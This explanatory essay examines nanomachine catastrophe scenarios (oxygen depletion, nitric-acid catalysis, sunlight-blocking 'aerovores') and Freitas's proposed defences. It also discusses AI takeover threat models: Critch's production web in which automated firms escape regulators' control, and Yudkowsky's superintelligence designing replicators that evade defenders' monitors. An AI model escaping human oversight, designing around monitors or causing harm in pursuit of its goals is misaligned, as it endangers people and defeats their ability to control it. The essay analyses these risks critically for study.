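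## Nanomachines that use up the oxygen

Freitas checked whether nanomachines that burned all living matter would run short of oxygen, and found that they would not. In the oxygen scenario, the machines use up so much oxygen that people and animals suffocate, even if the machines don't eat them.

No well-known book or paper sets the scenario out in full, and it is unclear who first proposed it. One of the closest statements is about highly intelligent machines rather than nanomachines. In *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, Bayley interviewed de Garis, an AI researcher at Xiamen University in China, who expected machines to become far more intelligent than people. He imagined them deciding that "this oxygen is bad for our circuitry" and getting rid of it. They would kill humanity without meaning to, much as a person kills bacteria by walking across a carpet.

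Oxygen corrodes metals, and even diamond burns in air at around 600 to 800 °C, but manufacturers already protect circuits by sealing them, which is far easier than changing a planet's air. De Garis also did not explain how the machines would remove the oxygen. A mindless nanomachine would have no motive to prevent corrosion, so it would remove oxygen only as a side effect of feeding or because someone had designed it to.

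### What removing the oxygen would take

Chemical reactions cannot destroy oxygen atoms, so the machines could remove oxygen from the air only by storing it or combining it with something else. Storage is impractical, because the air's oxygen, if liquefied, would cover the whole planet to a depth of about two metres. The machines would therefore need a great deal of a reductant, a material that reacts with oxygen and binds it. Hydrogen from water would not help, because splitting water releases exactly as much oxygen as burning the hydrogen consumes.

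The air holds about 1.19 × 10^18 kg of oxygen (Freitas used 1.1 × 10^18 kg). Atomic weights determine how much of each reductant would be needed to remove all the oxygen.

| Reductant | Reaction | Oxygen removed per kg | Amount needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | C + O2 → CO2 | 2.67 kg | 4.5 × 10^17 kg |
| Methane | CH4 + 2O2 → CO2 + 2H2O | 4 kg | 3.0 × 10^17 kg |
| Ferrous oxide | 4FeO + O2 → 2Fe2O3 | 0.11 kg | 1.1 × 10^19 kg |

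People would become impaired and then die before all the oxygen was gone. Oxygen makes up 20.9 per cent of dry air, and American workplace rules classify anything below 19.5 per cent as deficient. At around 16 per cent, people begin to lose judgement and coordination. Below about 10 per cent, most soon pass out, and at 6 per cent they die within minutes.

Those figures describe sudden exposure at sea level, and people can adapt to a slower change. Thousands of people live in the Peruvian mining town of La Rinconada, about 5,100 metres up, where a breath contains as much oxygen as it would at sea level if the air were 11 per cent oxygen. The machines would have to remove nearly a quarter of the oxygen to impair most people at sea level, and probably about half to kill most of them. People who live at high altitude would suffer much sooner.

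### Living matter and fossil fuels

Freitas calculated that burning all living matter would use 5.3 × 10^15 kg of oxygen, or 0.5 per cent of the air's supply. He treated living matter as pure glucose, which is 40 per cent carbon, although he had put the carbon in living matter at only 23 per cent. His own estimate of 1.1 × 10^15 kg of carbon gives

1.1 × 10^15 × 32/12 ≈ 2.9 × 10^15 kg

of oxygen, or about 0.25 per cent. With the lower modern estimate of 550 billion tonnes of carbon, the figure is about 0.12 per cent. Soil and peat hold several times as much carbon as living things do, but burning that too would probably use less than 1 per cent of the oxygen. Nobody would notice the difference while breathing.

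The machines would use even less oxygen if they kept some of the carbon for their own bodies. If all plants died, the main supply of new oxygen would end, but most of the things that consume oxygen would die too. Reactions with rock and volcanic gases would then take millions of years to use up the remaining oxygen.

Fossil fuels contain more carbon. Freitas listed up to 2 × 10^16 kg of carbon in coal, up to 2 × 10^16 kg in methane trapped under the seabed, and up to 3 × 10^14 kg in the remaining oil. Burning the coal would use about 5.3 × 10^16 kg of oxygen, and burning the oil would use about 10^15 kg. The methane would use about 1.07 × 10^17 kg, twice as much as the coal, because its hydrogen burns too. Burning all three would use 14 per cent of the air's oxygen, or 15 per cent using Freitas's figure for how much oxygen the air contains. Many later estimates of the methane are several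 times smaller, so the real total is probably well below that.

Even a 14 per cent loss would leave people at sea level with as much oxygen as people now get at 1,200 metres, which is lower than Denver. The carbon dioxide would do far more harm. The fuels contain more than 40 times as much carbon as the air now does. If all of it stayed in the air, carbon dioxide would make up about 2 per cent of the atmosphere, enough to cause headaches and heavy breathing. Carbon dioxide would have doubled more than five times, and at a typical estimate of 3 °C per doubling, the Earth would warm by about 16 °C. The oceans would absorb some of the gas, but too slowly to prevent a disaster.

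### Rock

Coal and oil are only a tiny part of the carbon that ancient life left behind. Oxygen built up in the air because sediments buried organic matter, so a large, matching amount of unburnt carbon must be underground. Most of it is scattered through ordinary sedimentary rock. Geologists estimate the total at around 10^19 kg, more than twenty times what would be needed to remove all the oxygen.

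The organic carbon in rock is hard to get at. Shale, a rock formed from mud, is often about 1 per cent organic carbon. To obtain 4.5 × 10^17 kg of carbon, the machines would have to process about 4.5 × 10^19 kg of such shale, equivalent to a layer 120 metres thick over all the land. They would gain about 0.33 MJ of energy from each kilogram of rock. Microbes already feed on this carbon where shale is exposed, but very slowly.

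Ferrous iron is the other large reductant in rock. Basalt, the dark volcanic rock that forms most of the ocean floor, is roughly one-tenth ferrous oxide by weight. Removing all the oxygen would take about 1.1 × 10^20 kg of basalt. At 3,000 kg per cubic metre, that much would cover the whole planet to a depth of about 70 metres, or the land alone to 240 metres. The Earth has plenty of basalt, since the ocean crust is several kilometres thick. But people extract only about 10^14 kg of all materials a year, and at that rate, mining this much basalt would take about a million years.

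Iron is also a poor source of energy. According to Freitas, bacteria that oxidise ferrous iron get only 0.75 MJ per kilogram, compared with 16 MJ for burning glucose. A machine that did no better would get about 0.06 MJ from a kilogram of basalt. Industrial mills use roughly that much energy to grind a kilogram of rock into powder, so little would be left for building more machines.

Sunlight could make up the shortfall. Freitas estimated that machines covering all the land could collect about 6 × 10^15 watts. Using all of that power, they could grind enough basalt in about 35 years. But like his grey lichens, they would crowd out plants, so most life on land would die long before the oxygen ran out.

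### The machines' own bodies

The bodies of the machines might seem a natural place for the oxygen to go. But a diamondoid machine that gets its carbon from the air does the opposite of what the scenario requires:

CO2 → C + O2.

A machine that builds its body from carbon dioxide releases 2.67 kg of oxygen for every kilogram of carbon it uses, and needs about 33 MJ of energy to separate the two. If machines turned the carbon from all the carbon dioxide now in the air into diamond, the amount of oxygen in the air would rise by about 0.2 per cent. Seawater holds much more carbon, about 3.8 × 10^16 kg on Freitas's figures, and a swarm made from all of it would raise the amount of oxygen by 8 or 9 per cent.

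The carbon in plants is already combined with hydrogen and oxygen in the same proportions as in water. Machines that consume plants could therefore turn them into diamond and water without taking oxygen from the air or releasing any. They would use oxygen from the air only for the plant matter they burned.

Diamondoid machines contain a little oxygen, between 4 and 7 per cent by weight in the designs that Freitas examined. To hold all the air's oxygen at 7 per cent, the machines would have to weigh about 1.7 × 10^19 kg, more than 3,000 times as much as all living things. Sapphire, another proposed building material, is nearly half oxygen, but the aluminium in rocks is already combined with oxygen. Extracting pure metal from the rocks would release that oxygen.

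### Turning the air into nitric acid

Nitrogen makes up 78 per cent of the air, and it can react with oxygen and water to form nitric acid:

2N2 + 5O2 + 2H2O → 4HNO3.

All the ingredients are readily available, so the machines would not need to mine anything. The reaction rarely happens because the two atoms in a nitrogen molecule are bound very tightly, which makes the activation energy (the energy needed to start the reaction) very high. Lightning can supply that energy, which is why thunderstorms make small amounts of nitric acid.

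A catalyst lowers this barrier without being used up. The University of Oxford's *The Rates of Chemical Reactions* describes a hypothetical universal catalyst that would speed up every reaction that can proceed without outside energy. It would quickly turn people and all other organic matter into carbon dioxide, water and nitrogen. Life can exist in air that contains oxygen only because these reactions have barriers.

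A catalyst cannot push a reaction past equilibrium, the point at which the reaction has no further tendency to proceed. With nitrogen and oxygen each at one atmosphere, the nitric acid reaction can proceed until the acid reaches 0.44 moles per litre (a mole is about 6 × 10^23 molecules). The Oxford text concludes that without the barrier, the oceans would become dilute nitric acid and the air would lose all its oxygen and much of its nitrogen.

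The size of the oceans makes it possible to estimate how far the reaction would go. The air contains about 3.7 × 10^19 moles of oxygen. Five molecules of oxygen make four of acid, so using all of it would produce 3.0 × 10^19 moles of acid. The oceans hold about 1.33 × 10^21 litres, which gives

3.0 × 10^19 / 1.33 × 10^21 ≈ 0.022 moles per litre.

This is a twentieth of the 0.44 limit, so the oceans could hold nearly all the acid that the air could supply. Their pH would fall from about 8, which is slightly alkaline, to about 1.7, which is between lemon juice and stomach acid.

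The reaction becomes less favourable as oxygen grows scarce, so it would stop before using all of it. At equilibrium, the concentrations of hydrogen ions and nitrate ions, the two parts into which the acid splits in water, satisfy

[H+] × [NO3−] = 0.44² × p(N2)^(1/2) × p(O2)^(5/4)

where p stands for the pressure of each gas in atmospheres. Solving this leaves oxygen at about 0.9 per cent of an atmosphere, or 4 per cent of the present amount. Standard tables of chemical energies suggest a lower limit than 0.44, about 0.23 moles per litre, and that would leave 11 per cent of the oxygen. Both calculations treat the sea as pure water at 25 °C, so they are only rough. Either result would be fatal to people, but the loss of nitrogen would be modest, at about a tenth. Limestone on the seabed would slowly neutralise the acid, which would let the reaction consume more oxygen and would also give off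 carbon dioxide.

This is the only way of removing the oxygen in which the raw materials are abundant, mixed together and available everywhere. It would also require no intelligence, since a catalyst works without any control. But no known catalyst can drive this reaction in ordinary air and water.

Bacteria come closest to making nitrate from nitrogen and oxygen, but they need two steps. Some turn nitrogen into ammonia, which takes a lot of energy and relies on nitrogenase, the enzyme that oxygen disables. Others combine the ammonia with oxygen to make nitrate. A third group keeps the nitrate from building up by using it in place of oxygen to consume organic matter, which returns the nitrogen to the air.

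A nanomachine might be able to break nitrogen molecules mechanically, but it would need energy to do so and would also have to build copies of itself. The reaction would yield some energy at first, then less and less as the acid accumulated. Nobody has designed such a machine, so it is hard to say how likely one is. The chemistry shows only that a lack of material would not prevent it.

### How long it would take

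The heat limit applies to oxygen as it does to eating living matter. Burning 4.5 × 10^17 kg of carbon at 33 MJ per kilogram would release about 1.5 × 10^25 joules, around 150 times what Freitas calculated for burning all living things. Suppose that the machines added heat equal to 1 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth, or 1.75 × 10^15 watts. They would need

1.5 × 10^25 / 1.75 × 10^15 ≈ 8.6 × 10^9 seconds,

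which is about 270 years. By Freitas's equation, this much heat would warm the Earth by roughly 0.7 °C.

Faster machines would make the planet hotter. Making nitric acid gives off much less heat, about 1.8 × 10^24 joules in total, so heat would limit the machines' speed less.

| Warming from the machines' heat | Burning carbon | Making nitric acid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 °C | 270 years | 33 years |
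| 4 °C | 47 years | 6 years |
| 19 °C | 9 years | 13 months |
| Earth reaches 100 °C | 15 months | 2 months |

Oxidising the iron in rock would release somewhat more heat than burning carbon for the same amount of oxygen, so using up the oxygen that way would take at least as long. The times for carbon also do not include the greenhouse effect of the carbon dioxide produced, which would replace the oxygen almost molecule for molecule at first. People would be poisoned or overheated before they suffocated. By the time oxygen had fallen from 21 to 17 per cent, the air could contain about 4 per cent carbon dioxide, which American safety authorities consider immediately dangerous to life or health.

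The machines' doubling time hardly matters here, because even a population that reached the heat limit within hours would still need years to remove the oxygen. If the machines burned carbon fast enough to use up the oxygen in a few hours, the heat would sterilise the planet before the oxygen ran out.

People would also detect the loss within weeks, when it was still far too small to affect anyone's breathing. Atmospheric chemists can measure changes in oxygen of about one part per million of the air. Machines that would take 47 years to remove all the oxygen would lower its level by about 12 parts per million a day, whereas burning fossil fuels now lowers it by only a few parts per million a year.

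### Where oxygen could run out sooner

A small, enclosed supply of oxygen is much easier to exhaust than the atmosphere's. Rusting steel has used up the oxygen in sealed ship compartments and killed sailors who entered them. Rusting requires no intelligence, but it was dangerous there only because fresh air could not get in.

The deep sea is similarly enclosed, because its water takes centuries to return to the surface. The oceans hold only about 7 × 10^15 kg of dissolved oxygen, 0.6 per cent as much as the air. On Freitas's figures, burning about a tenth of the methane under the seabed would use up all of this dissolved oxygen. The heat would not prevent this, since it would warm the oceans by only about 0.02 °C if spread evenly.

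His "grey plankton" might therefore use up enough oxygen to suffocate fish and most other animals below the sea's surface layer, although they could not suffocate animals on land. Bacteria that live without oxygen could then spread and give off hydrogen sulphide, a poisonous gas that some geologists blame for past extinctions. If the methane deposits are as small as many later estimates suggest, the machines would have to burn most of the methane to use up that much of the sea's oxygen.

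Freitas thought that people could detect such machines early. He calculated that machines releasing about 2 × 10^12 watts worldwide would create a temperature difference of 1 °C across the 100 metres of water above the seabed, which existing instruments could easily distinguish from natural variation. At that power, the machines would need more than 1,600 years to use up the dissolved oxygen, and currents would replace much of it in that time. A swarm would therefore have to release more heat than this detectable amount to use up the sea's oxygen. But he assumed that the heat moves through still water. Currents would carry some of it away, so a larger swarm might go unnoticed, especially if nobody was measuring the right part of the seabed.

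### An economy that does not need to breathe

Some writing on AI risk describes a much slower loss of oxygen that doesn't involve nanomachines. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, tells the story of a "production web". The story begins when companies start selling software that can do most of a manager's job. Firms that use it make decisions faster, so their rivals have to adopt it too.

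Automated companies in construction, materials and utilities then begin to trade mostly with one another. Some use robots that can make almost anything, given materials, electricity and a place to build. Together the companies can operate without outside supplies, and within a few years they replace nearly all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages. Each company roughly aims to produce as much as possible.

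For a while people benefit from goods so cheap that nobody can easily prove in court that the companies are doing harm. Regulators cannot follow what the companies are doing. By the time people realise that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down. Finally, the companies use up or spoil things that people need and machines do not. Critch's examples are farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

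Critch tells the story in three versions. In one, software replaces managers first, and in another it replaces engineers first. In the third, banks automate and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow faster, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. All three versions end the same way. Critch calls this kind of process a "robust agent-agnostic process" because it keeps going whichever people or machines carry out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, which still gets there even if one person wanders off or somebody else takes the lead.

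Competition drives the process, so repairing or shutting down one company's AI would not stop it. Critch therefore argues that people would need to reduce the competitive pressure as well as make individual systems care about human survival.

Critics find the last step hard to believe. They argue that an AI that served its company's owners would not let them run out of air, and that an AI that could build factories could presumably also secure a supply of oxygen. On this view, the story depends on the unstated assumption that the AIs are already pursuing the wrong goals, which is a more familiar problem.

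Supporters of the story answer that the goals could drift. A board might begin by meeting its AI regularly to check its decisions, then meet less often because the meetings slow the company down. Every board might wish the others would stop, but a company that stopped alone would lose ground to the rest. Companies could plausibly lose control of their machines this way, but it is a less convincing explanation of why they would fail to agree to keep the air breathable, particularly if the danger took centuries to develop.

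Oxygen is also the least likely of Critch's three resources to run out. At the present rate of fossil fuel use, industry would need about 30,000 years to consume it all, and the fuel would be gone long before then. An economy that ran on solar panels would need very little oxygen, and one that extracted pure metals from ores would release some. Farmland and fresh water are much scarcer, and a growing economy has uses for both. Machines might still remove the oxygen deliberately to prevent corrosion, as de Garis imagined, but they would have to process an enormous amount of rock or find the missing catalyst for making nitric acid.

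A more general argument does not depend on oxygen. Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* is an interview about a 2020 paper by Critch and David Krueger, which discusses "prepotent" AI, or AI that would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that people could not stop. Their "human fragility argument" is that humans can survive only in a narrow range of physical conditions, and most of the states in which such AI could leave the planet fall outside that range. Prepotent AI would therefore probably make the Earth unlivable unless people took great care to prevent this.

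People do need a narrow range of conditions, including the right temperature, clean water, food, enough oxygen and very little carbon dioxide, while many machines can work without any of these. But the argument treats the Earth's future state rather as if someone had picked it at random from all the possible ones. Machines would start from the Earth as it is and would change some conditions much more easily than others. They could alter the temperature or the amount of carbon dioxide within decades, as people are already doing, but oxygen would change far more slowly because the air contains about 500 times as much oxygen as carbon dioxide by volume. Human fragility is therefore a better reason to worry about heat, food and poisons than about suffocation.

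In the interview, Critch says that many ways of destroying the world would take years, unlike a car accident. He expects the danger to come mainly from externalities, the harms a company causes to people outside it, when many AIs and their owners compete. For example, a company that used up a little of everyone's oxygen would gain the whole benefit and suffer almost none of the loss.

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe in more detail how people might die without anyone intending it. They present the story as a possibility to avoid, not a forecast. Humanoid robots become common, gain legal rights and join the workforce, until they are the main producers and consumers in the world economy. People end up with little money or political power. Landowners find that solar panels and other machine infrastructure pay better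 than crops, so they stop farming. Pollution that doesn't harm machines also increases. The robots kill people who protest violently, and most of the rest starve within a few years of the end of agriculture.

Critch and Tsimerman do not mention oxygen, and their story is more plausible without it. A hectare of good wheat land might yield eight tonnes of grain a year, worth about $2,000. The same hectare covered in solar panels could produce about 1,000 megawatt-hours of electricity a year, worth about $40,000 at $40 per megawatt-hour, though installing the panels would cost much more than planting a crop. Farms survive partly because demand for electricity is limited and partly because hungry people will pay more for food as it becomes scarce. In the story, the machines' demand for power keeps growing, and people no longer have the money to outbid them.

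Another scenario comes closer to grey goo. AI systems that run companies build an economy that no longer needs people, then harvest living things, including humans, as fuel and as material for carbon-based successors. Burning everything they harvested would use well under 1 per cent of the oxygen in the air. The machines in both scenarios can plan, trade and defend themselves, so they are very different from a mindless replicator, even though nobody in the farming scenario sets out to kill anyone.

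## Airborne replicators that block sunlight, and whether they could be stopped

In the scenario Freitas called "gray dust", airborne machines called aerovores would block sunlight. These hypothetical replicators would use sunlight to build copies of themselves from atmospheric gases. They could threaten most life without eating or poisoning anything, because cutting off enough light would stop the growth of the plants and algae that nearly all other life depends on. Shading the whole planet would take less than a millionth of the carbon that machines would have to burn to use up its oxygen.

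Air supplies carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen (CHON), but hardly any of the silicon, sulphur and phosphorus that most nanomachine designs require. An aerovore would therefore have to consist almost entirely of CHON. Of three nanomachine parts that Freitas examined, a positioning device is 91 per cent CHON by weight, but a pump is only 37 per cent and a gear 30 per cent. He thought an all-CHON replicator would be very difficult to build, though possible in theory. His version is 62 per cent carbon, which it takes from carbon dioxide, so it would release oxygen as it grew.

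### How fast an aerovore could copy itself

A machine would gather carbon from the carbon dioxide molecules that strike it. Freitas assumed that binding sites cover a tenth of its surface, and that a molecule has to hit a site about a hundred times before it sticks. For a spherical machine with a radius of one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre), he calculated that gathering enough carbon for a copy would take 12,300 seconds, or nearly three and a half hours. But his equation, with the values he lists, gives about 12 seconds, so gathering carbon would hardly slow the machines. Entering the volume of a gas in litres instead of cubic metres would produce this thousandfold error.

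Sunlight is a much tighter limit. The time a machine needs to collect the energy for one copy is

T = (4 × ρ × E × r) / (3 × f × e × I)

where r is its radius and ρ its density (2,000 kg per cubic metre). E is the energy needed to build each kilogram, which he again took as 100 million joules. Half of the machine's surface collects light (f), and it converts a tenth of that light into useful energy (e). I is the strength of visible sunlight, which he put at 100 to 400 watts per square metre around noon on a clear day. At 400 watts, a machine with a radius of one micrometre needs about 13,000 seconds.

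Like the flies in Lem's novel, smaller machines collect more light for their weight, so halving the radius halves the copying time.

Finney's objection that 100 MJ per kilogram is too wasteful applies less to aerovores than to machines that eat living matter. Making diamond from carbon dioxide takes about 33 MJ per kilogram of carbon, however good the engineering, so building a kilogram of aerovore takes at least 20 MJ. Perfect chemistry would let aerovores replicate about five times faster, whereas Finney could imagine machines that eat living matter becoming a thousand times more efficient.

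### How small it could be

Ultraviolet light breaks chemical bonds, which limits how small an airborne replicator could be. The smallest one that Freitas thought possible would have 70 million atoms and a radius of about 59 nanometres (billionths of a metre). It would need a shield to survive in sunlight, and he chose graphite for this.

He assumed that a single broken bond would disable a machine, and he wanted each machine to survive the two days or so it needs to make 64 copies. In that time, about 3 × 10^11 ultraviolet photons would strike it. If one absorbed photon in a hundred breaks a bond, an unshielded machine of the same size would suffer about three billion breaks. A graphite shield 215 nanometres thick lets through only about one photon in three billion, so the machine would last just long enough. The shielded machine has a radius of about 275 nanometres and weighs a hundred times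 as much as the bare replicator.

### Two days to darkness

Freitas gave this machine a growth time of 2,750 seconds, or about 46 minutes. He counted the sky as fully covered when the machines' combined cross-sections equalled the surface area of the Earth. That would take about 2.1 × 10^27 machines with a total mass of 3.7 × 10^11 kg. They would contain less than 0.05 per cent of the carbon in the air, about as much as people now release from fossil fuels in just over a week.

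Starting from one machine, the time to full cover is

2,750 × ln(2.1 × 10^27) ≈ 2,750 × 63 ≈ 173,000 seconds,

or 2.0 days. The machines would block 1 per cent of sunlight after 1.85 days. Existing instruments can detect a change of about that size, so people would have roughly three and a half hours between noticing the machines and full cover.

These times are probably too short. As in his other calculations, he assumed that each part of a new machine starts working before the machine is complete. A growth time of 2,750 seconds also requires more than 500 watts of visible light per square metre, day and night, more than his own figure for noon. The table shows how the result changes if each copy starts work only when it is complete, and if the machines get 400 watts for only 12 hours a day.

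| Assumptions | 1% of sunlight blocked | Full cover | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas's figures | 1.85 days | 2.0 days | 3.5 hours |
| Copies finished before starting work | 2.7 days | 2.9 days | 5 hours |
| Same, with 12 hours of sunlight a day | 7.1 days | 7.7 days | 13.5 hours |

All three rows leave out the time the machines need to spread. Machines released in one place would take about a month to circle the world on ordinary winds, and a dark patch would form over one region long before then. The rows therefore apply only to machines that start out spread around the planet.

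Yudkowsky pointed out an error in the other direction. Assuming that one broken bond disables a machine is cautious for showing that the machine could work, but not for estimating how fast a dangerous one could multiply. He expected designers to make machines that tolerate all sorts of faults, and suggested trying 1,000, 10,000 or more broken bonds. With 10,000, Freitas's equations give a radius of about 170 nanometres, full cover in a day and a quarter, and a warning of about two hours. Yudkowsky was right, but the effect is modest because thinning the shield by 23 nanometres lets in ten times as much ultraviolet light.

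Even at full cover, more than a third of the sunlight would get through, because the machines would often lie in one another's shadows. At the growth rate Freitas assumed, they would block 95 per cent of the light about two hours later.

### Why the growth then slows

Once the machines cover the sky, they face the same limit as machines that cover the ground, because each new one takes its light from the others. The swarm then adds a fixed mass per second instead of doubling. Freitas called this the "opacity brake", but it would take effect only after the machines had blocked most of the light.

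He calculated that the swarm would grow by about 1.4 × 10^8 kg per second and use up the rest of the carbon dioxide in 72 days. That rate requires about 8 per cent of all the sunlight reaching the Earth, but he had assumed that the machines use only 5 per cent of the visible light that strikes them. On that assumption, using up the carbon dioxide would take roughly eight months.

In still air, a machine with a radius of 275 nanometres would take about 16 years to fall 10 km. Rain usually washes fine dust out of the lower air within a week or two, but that is far too slow to hold back a population that doubles in less than a day. Some machines could also keep copying themselves after landing. These would block light from plants without darkening the sky, though people would soon notice grey dust on everything.

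### How Freitas proposed to stop them

Freitas wanted to prevent dangerous replicators as well as fight them, so he called for an immediate international moratorium on building artificial replicators that forage for themselves, though not on simulating them in software. He considered other kinds safe, such as those with a "broadcast architecture", which receive their instructions from an outside transmitter and stop copying themselves when it is switched off.

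To detect replicators, he recommended satellites that would continuously scan the Earth's surface in infrared for unexplained hot spots. This method suits machines that burn living matter, but aerovores would be harder to detect because they run on sunlight that would have warmed the ground or the air anyway, so they add little heat.

Dust monitors are more promising. Those used in chip factories' clean rooms can detect ten particles per cubic metre, while aerovores would number about 500 million per cubic metre at full cover. Monitors could therefore in principle detect the machines long before they covered the sky. But this would extend Freitas's three and a half hours to only about 14, because the population grows so quickly. The monitors would also have to tell the machines from ordinary dust. Quiet country air contains up to 20 million dust particles per cubic metre, about four times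 the concentration of aerovores that would block 1 per cent of the light.

He proposed removing the aerovores by sweeping the air with a net. Planes or rockets would release defensive robots just above them. Each robot would carry about 5 centimetres of carbon fibre, one nanometre thick, and spread it into a small mesh with holes too fine for an aerovore to pass through. Together the meshes would cover the entire planet. The robots would then descend at 10 centimetres a second, trapping the aerovores in bags, and reach the ground after about 24 hours. The plan needs 4.4 × 10^22 robots, which together would weigh only 88,000 tonnes, or 88 kg for each of a million launch sites.

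The robots could not copy themselves, so they could not become a second plague. They would be much simpler than aerovores, since they would not have to make their own parts. They would also have to check birds and insects for aerovores before letting them through. Freitas estimated that when aerovores blocked 1 per cent of the light, each bird would carry about 40 of them in its air passages, and one insect in a thousand would carry one.

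A 24-hour sweep could not prevent darkness if people had only a few hours' warning. Freitas answered that the machines would stop multiplying exponentially once they covered the sky, so the defenders could catch up. But as the sweep cleared the air, any machines it missed would have sunlight again. If they doubled every 2,750 seconds, a single survivor could have nearly three billion descendants a day later.

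Freitas suggested that defenders with 10,000 times as much net, moving a hundredth as fast, could filter the whole atmosphere every 15 minutes. They would then need to catch only about one machine in five on each pass to make the population shrink. The net would weigh about 44 million tonnes, and the robots to carry it would weigh far more.

### The dispute over the defence

Finney called the aerovore an "amazingly virulent threat" and thought the net was unpromising. If the defenders missed any machines, he wrote, they would have to start over. He doubted that anyone could build a replicator from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen alone, and said people had better hope this was impossible.

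Finney had made a broader objection two days earlier, that Freitas treated detection as the hard part of the problem and assumed that destroying the machines would be comparatively easy. Where Freitas did describe a defence, it was far more advanced than the attackers, which on his figures used energy less efficiently than plants. To protect living things from machines designed to destroy them, he imagined 10^21 microscopic robots that would enter and inspect every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year. Finney thought this would be among the most sophisticated uses of nanotechnology imaginable. He argued that by the time anyone could build such a system, simpler replicators could have wiped out the world many times over.

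Freitas's paper gives three reasons to expect defenders to win while the attackers are still multiplying. The defenders can build a large stock of robots in advance. They can concentrate on fighting, while the attackers must also copy themselves and hide. And wrecking a complicated machine usually takes less effort than building one. Freitas assumes that both sides have equally good technology. Once the attackers stopped copying themselves and started destroying things, only the advantage of preparing in advance would remain in full.

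Finney noted that people usually make the third argument in reverse, saying attackers have the advantage because they only have to destroy, while defenders must preserve. Which version is right depends on what the defenders have to protect. They could burn an infested warehouse to destroy the replicators inside, but that method wouldn't work for replicators spread through the atmosphere.

Robert Bradbury, who had reviewed drafts of the paper and prepared its web version, defended it in the same email discussion. He said it assumed that defenders and replicators would have roughly equal technology, whether crude or sophisticated. The defence would begin with satellites and gas detectors that already existed, rather than robots inspecting every cell, and would improve as nanotechnology did. He was alarmed when he first read that machines might eat the living world in 20 months, but after thinking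 about monitoring he decided that 20 months left a wide margin of safety.

Bradbury suggested a worldwide network of briefcase-sized instruments to sample air and water for unusual gases, but these detectors would give much less warning of aerovores. By the time aerovores blocked 1 per cent of sunlight, they would have taken less than 0.001 per cent of the carbon dioxide, and natural variation would easily hide such a small change. The margin would also be days instead of months.

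The weapons he proposed have the same weakness. Neutron beams, fire and, as a last resort, nuclear bombs could sterilise a small area. An unsigned reply, apparently from Finney, objected that defenders might be able to destroy a few hundred hot spots but not millions or billions. Bradbury had argued that replicators would grow quickly only where food was plentiful, which would make the hot spots easier to find. This would not help against aerovores, because their food, carbon dioxide, is almost everywhere. Freitas and Merkle include a warning that airborne and ocean-going replicators "deserve special concern", because cleaning up an outbreak might severely disrupt the whole area.

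Yudkowsky, who had also commented on the paper before publication, thought its battles were too simple. Military replicators, he wrote, would not wait for somebody to sweep them into nets. If the defenders' robots could detect the attackers, the attackers could probably detect the robots and hide. He compared Freitas's analysis to showing that a computer rejects wrong passwords almost every time, then concluding that the internet is secure. In practice, intruders get in through human mistakes and tricks that nobody foresaw.

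Bradbury replied that dodging nets would take time and energy that the machines could otherwise use for copying themselves. The nets might also drive them into places where they ran out of resources. He compared the contest to an infection. A large injection of streptococcus bacteria would put a person in serious danger, but the immune system would probably destroy a single bacterium before it could multiply much.

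The comparison supports Bradbury's claim that early action matters, but the atmosphere has no equivalent of the body's immune system. Defenders would have to build tens of thousands of tonnes of robots before they knew whether anyone could make an aerovore. Bradbury compared failing to stockpile defences to practising medicine without a supply of antibiotics. Freitas makes a reasonable case that defenders could win if they had prepared, but gives little reason to think they would do so.

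### Yudkowsky's "diamondoid bacteria"

The idea of an airborne replicator reappeared two decades later in arguments about artificial intelligence. *AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a list of 43 reasons to expect artificial general intelligence to be lethal, includes a scenario in which an AI far more capable than people designs "diamondoid bacteria". Like Freitas's aerovores, these machines would "replicate with solar power and atmospheric CHON", as Yudkowsky is quoted in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, an essay that investigates the idea.

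Yudkowsky's machines would hide inside people's bodies and then attack everyone at once, so they would not have to block sunlight. He called the scenario a lower bound, meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this well and might find something better. The scenario therefore illustrates what such an AI could do and is not a prediction about nanomachines.

He also suggested that the machines might join together into tiny rockets or jets and ride the jet stream, which would let them spread faster than Freitas described. Freitas had left the jet streams out of his estimate. They blow at 30 to 75 metres a second, fast enough to carry something halfway round the world in three to eight days. But they blow mainly from west to east, so the machines would still take time to reach the tropics and the poles.

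If a superintelligence designed the replicators, the defenders would lose most of what Freitas and Bradbury relied on. Freitas assumed that both sides had equal technology, but a superintelligence might be far ahead. Bradbury allowed for this possibility in 2000, when he wrote that deliberately designed replicators implied either rough equality between the two sides or "a huge disparity", which would call for conventional weapons. Those weapons would be little use against machines that people had not noticed. Defenders can prepare only for threats that somebody has foreseen, and the designer could study their monitors and choose a design that the monitors would miss.

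If the defenders also had powerful AI, they might design monitors and countermeasures as quickly as the attacker designed replicators, which would restore something like the equality that Freitas assumed. Yudkowsky's scenario is most threatening if one AI is well ahead of all the others, or if the other AIs do not side with people.

Like the redesigned algae that Yudkowsky also imagined, the diamondoid bacteria could be mindless, because the AI would do the planning. But even a superintelligence could not make diamond from carbon dioxide with less than the minimum energy that physics requires, or collect more sunlight than falls on its machines, so an aerovore of the size that Freitas described could not copy itself in a few seconds. A reader of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* asked what, other than physical difficulty, could count as evidence that a superintelligence could not do something.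 Human failures to build such machines are weaker evidence than these physical limits, because Yudkowsky's argument already assumes a designer that can succeed where people have failed.

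## Whether such nanomachines can be built

Living cells prove that a machine about a micrometre across can copy itself. But cells are soft and full of water, while the nanomachines that Drexler and Freitas described would be stiff and dry inside. They would copy themselves by mechanosynthesis, which means making molecules by pushing atoms or molecular fragments into place. Nobody has built such a machine, and scientists disagree about whether anybody could.

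### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known dispute was between Drexler and Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who won a Nobel Prize for the discovery of fullerenes, which are hollow carbon molecules. Drexler proposed machines he called assemblers, which would guide chemical reactions by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right positions. Smalley wrote in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (Scientific American, 2001) that such machines would "never" arrive.

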